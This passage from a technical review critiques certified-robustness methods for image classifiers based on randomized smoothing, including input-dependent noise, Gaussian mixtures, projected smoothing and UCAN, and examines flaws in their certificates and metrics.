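The guarantee requires smooth noise densities and slope limits that hold at every input, but solving the linear programs establishes the limits only at the data points. In the appendix, Anderson and colleagues argue that a suitable scheme always exists because the noise found for a given point can be used at every input. This removes the part of the slope caused by changing noise, but the base classifier's average slope can still exceed the limit at other inputs.

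A one-dimensional example, which is not in their paper, shows the problem. Suppose the score for class 1 is 0.5 + 0.4 cos x, class 2 has the rest, and the noise lies between −5 and 5. At x = 0, noise with a narrow symmetric density around zero gives class 1 a score of almost 0.9. The score's average slope under this noise is zero by symmetry, so it satisfies the slope limit for any C. With C = 0.1, the formula certifies a radius of almost 4. Yet if every input receives this noise, the prediction changes at x = π/2, or about 1.57. The base classifier's slope reaches 0.4, four times the assumed limit.

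The argument does hold when the base classifier's own Lipschitz constant is no larger than C, because smoothing with the same noise everywhere cannot increase that constant. This condition is most likely to be met at low σ, where C is large. At high σ, C may be smaller than the network's constant, which Anderson and colleagues do not report. The apparent advantage of the optimised noise is therefore least certain at high σ, where it is largest. Even a valid radius applies to a classifier that uses one point's noise everywhere, so an average over many points does not describe any single classifier. Anderson and colleagues do describe the comparison as pointwise.

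The interpolated classifier from the main experiment has no certificate either, but one could be derived from C = L + K. For two data points a distance D apart, with weights inversely proportional to distance, the mixing changes any score by at most 1/D per unit of distance. In the experiment D is 6, so mixing adds about 0.17 to L. On real data, points with different labels can lie much closer together, which would make C larger and the radii smaller.

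The optimum also conflicts with the requirement of a smooth density. In the cosine example, the best distribution puts all its probability on zero noise, where the score peaks, and a distribution concentrated at a single point has no density. More generally, a theorem in de Klerk and Laurent's survey implies that if the scores and their slopes are continuous, some optimal distribution puts all its probability on finitely many noise values. For two classes, d + 1 values are enough, one for each entry of the average slope and one for the total probability.

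Smooth densities can often come close to such an optimum, but if none reaches it, the guarantee as stated does not apply to the optimal noise. In the extreme case where the noise takes only one value, the method just shifts the input before classifying it, much as biased smoothing does for a linear classifier.

### Is the average radius worth maximising?

Many papers on randomized smoothing compare methods by average certified radius. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that the field should abandon this metric. They prove that a classifier that always predicts the same class can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius, given enough noisy copies of each input. Noise never changes its prediction, so its certified radius on inputs from that class keeps growing as more copies are sampled.

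They illustrate this with balanced two-class data and σ = 1, comparing the constant classifier with one that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 at every input. The constant classifier has a higher average radius with 50 noisy copies (0.565 against 0.544), a lower one with 100 (0.750 against 0.756), and a higher one with 200 (0.913 against 0.909). It continues to have the higher average radius with more than 200 copies, although it is wrong on half the data.

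The metric also favours inputs that are already easy. Raising a probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much radius as raising one from 0 to 0.76. To show how this affects training, Sun and colleagues built a method that discards hard images and concentrates on easy ones. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, it raised the average radius from 0.534 to 0.844 compared with ordinary training on noisy images, while accuracy without an attack fell from 51.5% to 42.0%. Certified accuracy at radius 2.0 rose from 6.0% to 20.6%, but the average radius doesn't show the losses on hard images. They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, or the full distribution of the probabilities used to compute the radii.

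This criticism applies to the stated goal of Anderson and colleagues. A constant classifier has an infinite radius r for every input in its class, so it would be optimal if smoothing could produce it from the base classifier. The criticism applies much less to their linear program, whose objective cannot exceed 1/(2C) for any input and becomes negative when the correct class scores below one half. On balanced two-class data, the constant classifier averages zero, while a classifier that gives the correct class a score of 0.9 on every input averages 0.4/C. They replaced the radius with a linear bound to make the problem tractable, but this also removes the reward for giving up accuracy on one class to increase the radius on another.

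### Mixtures of Gaussians

Anderson later returned to non-standard noise with a simpler proposal. Rostermundt and Anderson (2025), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Mixture-of-Gaussians Randomized Smoothing*, combine several Gaussians with different standard deviations and use the same combination at every input. They compute the certified radius by putting the largest of these standard deviations into the standard formula. On CIFAR-10, they report that the mixture comes close to the widest Gaussian alone in both accuracy without an attack and maximum certified radius, and has much higher certified accuracy at radii in between.

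The theorem and the experiments seem to use different kinds of noise. In the theorem, the noise is the sum of one independent draw from each Gaussian. That sum is also Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of the individual variances, so the scheme is standard smoothing with a larger σ. The certificate is valid but smaller than the one the standard formula gives.

One experiment uses 100 Gaussians with standard deviations spaced evenly between 0.25 and 0.5. Their sum has a standard deviation of about 3.8, which would overwhelm an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, yet the reported accuracy without an attack is close to that for σ = 0.5. The code probably drew each noise vector from one Gaussian chosen at random, which is what a mixture normally means. This also fits the paper's explanation of the gains, that narrower Gaussians fill the space inside the widest one's shell.

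For a mixture of that kind, the formula can certify a radius that is too large. For example, with an equal mixture of σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 and a flat boundary at a distance of 0.5, the correct class has probability 0.977 under the first Gaussian and 0.841 under the second, which average 0.909. The formula certifies a radius of 0.67, but the prediction changes at 0.5. If the experiments did use true mixtures, this error could account for some or all of the reported gain. Rostermundt and Anderson cite an earlier certificate for mixtures that bounds the raw scores instead and, like the linear program's bound, has a fixed ceiling.

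### A smaller search with a valid certificate

Sun and colleagues' dual smoothing method searches over only two or three values of σ, far fewer options than the linear program has, but its certificate is valid because σ is constant within each certified ball.

To train the network that chooses σ, they compute each training image's certified radius at every candidate level, using only 100 noisy copies. The training target gives each level some credit according to its radius. If the radii at three levels are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, a wrong choice reduces the radius by only 0.1, but if they are 0, 1.6 and 0, a wrong choice reduces it to 0. The certificate also allows a different classifier for each σ, so the network can send images to models specialised for low or high noise.

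The CIFAR-10 results show how much of the potential gain survives. Certified accuracies, in percent, are:

| Noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fixed, σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Dual, same classifier | 68.3 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
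| Dual, fine-tuned classifier | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 6.7 |

If σ were chosen perfectly for each image, and certifying that choice did not limit the radius, dual smoothing would match or beat the best fixed noise level at every radius. In practice, with the same classifier, it does worse than the best fixed level at every radius. Errors in choosing σ, and the small radii within which that choice is certified, outweigh the benefit of varying σ between images. Fine-tuning the classifier for the chosen noise levels puts dual smoothing ahead at radii of 1.75 and above, but the fixed-noise classifiers in this comparison were not fine-tuned.

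## Smoothing after projection to fewer dimensions

In *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) add Gaussian noise with a fixed σ in a lower-dimensional space. Their classifier first removes from each image the directions in which the training images hardly vary, then applies randomized smoothing to what remains. Because the noise doesn't depend on the input, the method avoids the problems of input-dependent smoothing. The certified region extends without limit along every direction that the classifier removes.

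### Why a ball covers so little

Suppose each pixel value lies between −½ and ½. All possible images then form a cube with edges of length 1 and a volume of 1. A ball of radius 0.5 around the centre just touches the cube's faces. It fills 79% of the cube in two dimensions, 0.25% in ten, and about 10⁻⁴³⁹⁰ of it in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. In 3,072 dimensions, the cube's corners are 27.7 from the centre, nearly all its volume lies far outside the ball, and a ball with a volume of 1 would need a radius of 13.4.

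At a fixed noise level σ, Gaussian smoothing cannot certify radii that grow with the input dimension d. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper limit on the certified radius for any continuous noise that is symmetric about zero. The limit is 5/√d times the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise. Gaussian noise vectors have a length of about σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel and the limit stays near 5σ in any dimension.

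Real images fill very little of the cube and, according to the manifold hypothesis, lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions. On CIFAR-10, 620 directions account for 99% of the variance. Adversarial perturbations mostly point away from this surface, so projecting onto the high-variance directions should remove much of the perturbation. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) supports this in part. The highest-variance directions contribute very little to adversarial perturbations, but a direction in the middle of the ranking contributes more than one at the bottom. A projection that removes only the lowest-variance directions may therefore leave some of those most useful to an attacker.

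### Projection, noise and reconstruction

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the training images vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Pfrommer and colleagues put the first p directions, each of length one, into the columns of a matrix U. The classifier then works in four steps:

1. It reduces the image x to p numbers, Uᵀx.
2. It adds independent Gaussian noise to each of these numbers.
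3. It multiplies the result by U to rebuild an image with d numbers.
4. It runs the base classifier on the rebuilt image.

The method averages the scores over many noisy copies, as in standard smoothing. The rebuilt images lose some detail, so Pfrommer and colleagues fine-tune the network on them for 20 epochs. They use p = 450 for CIFAR-10 and p = 150 for SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Random directions generally gave worse certificates on CIFAR-10, even with 1,500 of them.

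Awasthi, Jain and colleagues had already used the same construction in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (NeurIPS 2020) to certify larger ordinary balls. They show that adding noise within the kept directions is equivalent to adding it in every direction and then projecting. The classifier is therefore a standard smoothed classifier whose network begins with a projection. At the same σ, a noise vector in fewer dimensions is shorter, so they could raise σ without obscuring the image. With a certified accuracy of at least 35% at radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10, their accuracy on clean images was about 65%, compared with 50% for the adversarially trained smoothing of Salman, Li and colleagues.

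Pfrommer and colleagues name *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (Zeng, Su and Huang, 2021) as the only earlier certified method for general models that reduces dimension at the input. The method adds noise partway through a network. The layers before that point never increase the distance between two inputs, so a radius certified inside the network also holds for the image. This method too certifies only balls. Zeng, Su and Huang aimed to speed up certification, and they cut the time on CIFAR-10 from about 12 to 8 seconds per image.

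### The certified region

Changing x by δ changes the p kept numbers by Uᵀδ. If the Gaussian certificate gives a radius R in the smaller space, the prediction stays the same for every perturbation with

‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R.

A perturbation at right angles to all the kept directions has Uᵀδ = 0, so it satisfies the condition at any size. The region is a p-dimensional ball extended along the other d − p directions. In three dimensions with p = 2, it is an infinitely long cylinder.

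This region contains the ordinary ball of radius R, because projection never makes a vector longer, so ‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ R. It therefore includes every perturbation in the ball that Awasthi and colleagues would certify for the same classifier. Checking whether a given perturbation lies in the region takes one matrix multiplication.

### Bounding the volume

The region has infinite volume, so Pfrommer and colleagues count only the part inside the cube of possible images. They can't compute this volume exactly, so they derive a lower bound from a theorem that Vaaler proved in 1979. Under this theorem, any flat slice through the centre of a cube with sides of length 1 has a volume of at least 1, measured in the slice's own dimension. For example, any line through the centre of a square with sides of length 1 has a length of at least 1 inside the square.

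For an image away from the centre, the slice along the removed directions may miss the centre too. Let t be the smallest value, over all points on that slice, of the largest absolute entry. It is zero if the slice passes through the centre. Pfrommer and colleagues fit a smaller cube around the point that attains t, apply Vaaler's theorem there, and multiply by the volume of the p-dimensional ball. Their Theorem 2 gives

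volume ≥ [π^(p/2) / Γ(p/2 + 1)] · R^p · (1 − 2R − 2t)^(d−p),

for R no larger than ½ − t. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The factor that falls factorially now depends on p instead of d, which is why the bound can greatly exceed the volume of a d-dimensional ball.

A larger R increases the ball but leaves less room for the slice, so the bound can fall as R grows. Any radius below a certified one is also certified, and Proposition 3 picks the best:

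r* = min{R, p(1 − 2t)/(2d)}.

If the projection keeps only the horizontal direction of a square (d = 2) and the input is at the centre with R = 0.25, then t = 0 and the best radius is also 0.25. The bound is 2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.25, compared with an area of 0.196 for the disc of radius 0.25. The actual region is a vertical strip with an area of 0.5, twice the bound.

The bound is much weaker near an edge. When the input is at (0.4, 0), t is 0.4. The best radius then falls to 0.05 and the bound falls to 0.01, although the strip still covers 0.35 of the square.

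Finding t requires a linear program, which took about 16 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. Pfrommer and colleagues couldn't fit it in memory for ImageNet, where an image has 150,528 numbers. Their program lists every removed direction, which would take about 180 GB at that size. This memory limit may be avoidable, because a point lies on the slice exactly when its p kept numbers match those of x. Writing the program that way would need only U, or about 1.2 GB for 1,000 directions. The memory limit affects only the measurement of volume, since the certificate doesn't use t.

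### Attacks in the removed directions

The extra region matters only if attackers can exploit the directions it covers. To test this, Pfrommer and colleagues modified projected gradient descent so that it changes images only in directions of low variance. For CIFAR-10, these are all but the 620 directions with the highest variance. After each gradient step, the attack solves a quadratic program that keeps the perturbation in those low-variance directions and every pixel within its limits.

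Both attacks targeted a network trained on noisy images but not smoothed. The restricted attack succeeded about as often as the ordinary attack when allowed to change each pixel by roughly four times as much. It did far better than random noise of the same size, even though the computation it required limited it to 5 steps, compared with 40 for the ordinary attack. So the network depended on directions that carry almost none of the variance in the data.

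A second experiment compared smoothed classifiers on 500 CIFAR-10 images. It limited both the change to any pixel and the length of the perturbation's component in the high-variance directions. Projected smoothing had the same accuracy at all three pixel limits, so it needs only one column. Accuracies under attack, in percent, are:

| High-variance length | Standard, 8/255 | Standard, 16/255 | Standard, 32/255 | Projected, all limits |
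|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 71 | 59 | 79 |
| 0.25 | 65 | 60 | 50 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 54 | 50 | 39 | 58 |
| 1.0 | 34 | 28 | 20 | 35 |

At a high-variance length of 0, projected smoothing removes the entire perturbation, so the pixel limit has no effect and the 79% is the classifier's accuracy on clean images in this test. Standard smoothing loses 17 points as the pixel limit rises from 8/255 to 32/255. At the higher limit, a perturbation can be almost 7 units long, far beyond any radius that standard smoothing certifies here. Both classifiers lose accuracy quickly once an attacker can also use the high-variance directions. Their accuracies differ by one point at the smallest pixel limit and a high-variance length of 1.0.

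### The measured volumes

The main comparison uses the median volume among correctly classified images. Volumes are powers of ten, so −3175 means 10⁻³¹⁷⁵.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 volume | SVHN accuracy | SVHN volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected smoothing | 85.8% | −3175 | 91.4% | −1578 |
| Standard smoothing | 87.8% | −4377 | 92.6% | −4280 |
| ANCER | 87.4% | −3881 | 91.2% | −4031 |
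| ℓ1 balls | 83.8% | −9573 | 93.0% | −9573 |
| ℓ∞ balls | 85.4% | −6102 | 92.6% | −6171 |

*ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021), the strongest of the baselines, gives each pixel value its own noise level σᵢ, which turns the certified ball into an ellipsoid that is longer in the directions with more noise. For each image, it searches for the levels that maximise the ellipsoid's volume, while trying to keep the ellipsoid large enough to contain the largest ball that equal noise levels would certify. The largest levels tend to fall on background pixels.

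Because these levels vary with the input, ANCER's certificates are invalid without the memory-based repair. Pfrommer and colleagues leave out the memory and measure each ellipsoid as if its noise applied to every input. They call the result an upper bound for any method of this kind. That is true only if the search finds the largest ellipsoid, but the result is still a generous baseline.

Projected smoothing beats it by 706 orders of magnitude on CIFAR-10 and 2,453 on SVHN. Spread over 3,072 dimensions, these gains are factors of about 1.7 and 6.3 per dimension. The gains over standard smoothing are factors of 2.5 and 7.6 per dimension.

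### What the volume leaves out

Projection increases the certified volume, but Pfrommer and colleagues find that the radii certified in the projected space are close to those of standard smoothing. On CIFAR-10, the median volume certified by standard smoothing corresponds to a radius of about 0.5. An attacker limited only by Euclidean length would use the directions that the projection keeps, where the projected certificate extends about as far as the standard one.

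The reported volumes also barely reflect how well the smoothing worked. With p = 450 on CIFAR-10, Proposition 3 never uses a radius above 0.073. For t = 0.4, which Pfrommer and colleagues consider typical of natural images, the limit is 0.015, and any larger certified radius gives the same bound. Putting t = 0.4 into the formula gives a volume of about 10⁻³¹⁶⁰, close to the reported median, and the calculation uses no information about how the network performed under noise. Certified radii thirty times smaller would have produced nearly the same result. This is a weakness of the bound, since the true region does grow with the certified radius, and the actual volumes may be much larger.

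Volume can also be misleading, because a classifier that always predicts the same class certifies the whole cube, with a volume of 1. Like the average certified radius, volume means little without accuracy beside it. Projection lowers accuracy only modestly here, by two points on CIFAR-10 and about one on SVHN. Eiras and colleagues also propose a stricter comparison, in which one certificate is better than another only if its region contains the other's. Projected smoothing passes this test for an image when its radius is at least as large as standard smoothing's.

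The extra volume may add little protection even against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. If each pixel can change by at most ε, Awasthi and colleagues show that the projected perturbation can have a length of up to ε times a number between √p and √d, depending on the projection. For CIFAR-10 with p = 450, that number is between 21 and 55. A radius of 0.5 would therefore certify changes of about 6/255 per pixel at best and 2.3/255 at worst, which is what standard smoothing gives. Ordinary principal components are probably near the worst case, since a uniform change in brightness lies almost entirely within the leading ones. Awasthi and colleagues search for sparse components instead to keep the number low.

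### Invariance to changes that people notice

A guarantee that a classifier's output won't change is harmful when the correct label does change. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this on an MNIST classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% when each pixel could change by up to 0.4 of the brightness range. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn them into other digits. For 88% of the edited images, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label. The classifier matched the judges on only 12% of the edited images. The proof was correct, but it assumed that changes within the limit would not alter the true label.

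Tramèr and colleagues warn that on CIFAR-10, changes of 32/255 per pixel can be meaningful. Pfrommer and colleagues, whose attacks change pixels by up to this amount, reply that people can still easily classify the attacked images. They add that perturbations in the removed directions are less visible than ordinary ones of the same size, probably because the high-variance directions contain most of an image's content.

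That is reasonable for the images shown, but they come from an attack designed to fool a network, not to change what a person sees. The certificate also allows much larger changes in the removed directions, limited only by the range of pixel values. Accuracy falls only slightly, so the detail normally found in those directions matters little for these labels. But someone might still be able to draw a recognisable outline using fine detail alone, which the classifier would ignore. The risk seems greater in tasks where fine detail decides the answer, such as finding hairline cracks.

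Ordinary networks have similar blind spots. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) changed one image towards another in small steps that left the network's confidence almost unchanged. They turned an image of a goose into one that people see as a terrier, while the network still predicted "goose" with high confidence. They found such paths for both normally and adversarially trained networks. This kind of failure therefore also occurs without projection, but projection guarantees it for any meaningful change that lies in the removed directions.

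### Scaling the noise in each pixel

Projection either keeps a direction or removes it. In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) use a more gradual method, UCAN, which multiplies the noise in each pixel value by a scale σᵢ and may also add an offset μᵢ. If R is the certified radius for the noise before scaling, the prediction holds for every perturbation δ with √(Σ(δᵢ/σᵢ)²) ≤ R. The projected region is a limiting case of their more general theorem, which allows noise along rotated axes. If a classifier ignores a direction, noise in that direction doesn't change its scores, so the noise scale in that direction can grow without limit.

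On CIFAR-10, Hong and colleagues report 65% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 2.25, against 23% for the best earlier method in their comparison. This result comes from a version in which small networks choose the scales and offsets for each image. They argue that this version is sound because the noise depends only on the clean image and stays fixed for every perturbed copy. But a classifier in use receives only the perturbed image, and their prediction procedure would compute new noise from it. Unlike Sun and colleagues, they don't check that the noise stays constant within the certified ball.

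The offsets make this more serious because a network could recognise an image's class and choose an offset that turns the image into a typical member of that class. Nearly all noisy copies would then get the same label, and the formula would certify a large radius even for an image very close to a decision boundary. Hong and colleagues observe large offsets in practice. Anderson and Sojoudi's biased smoothing also shifts its input, but its certificate stops at the halfway plane, before the direction of the shift can change.

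UCAN has two other versions that avoid the problem by using the same scales for every image. One follows a fixed pattern with less noise at the centre of the image, and the other learns a single set of scales and offsets for the whole dataset. They improve certified accuracy at a given ℓ2 radius only slightly, though the fixed pattern lowers it on CIFAR-10. Their gains in volume are much larger, because the ℓ2 radius depends on the smallest scale, while the volume depends on the product of all the scales.
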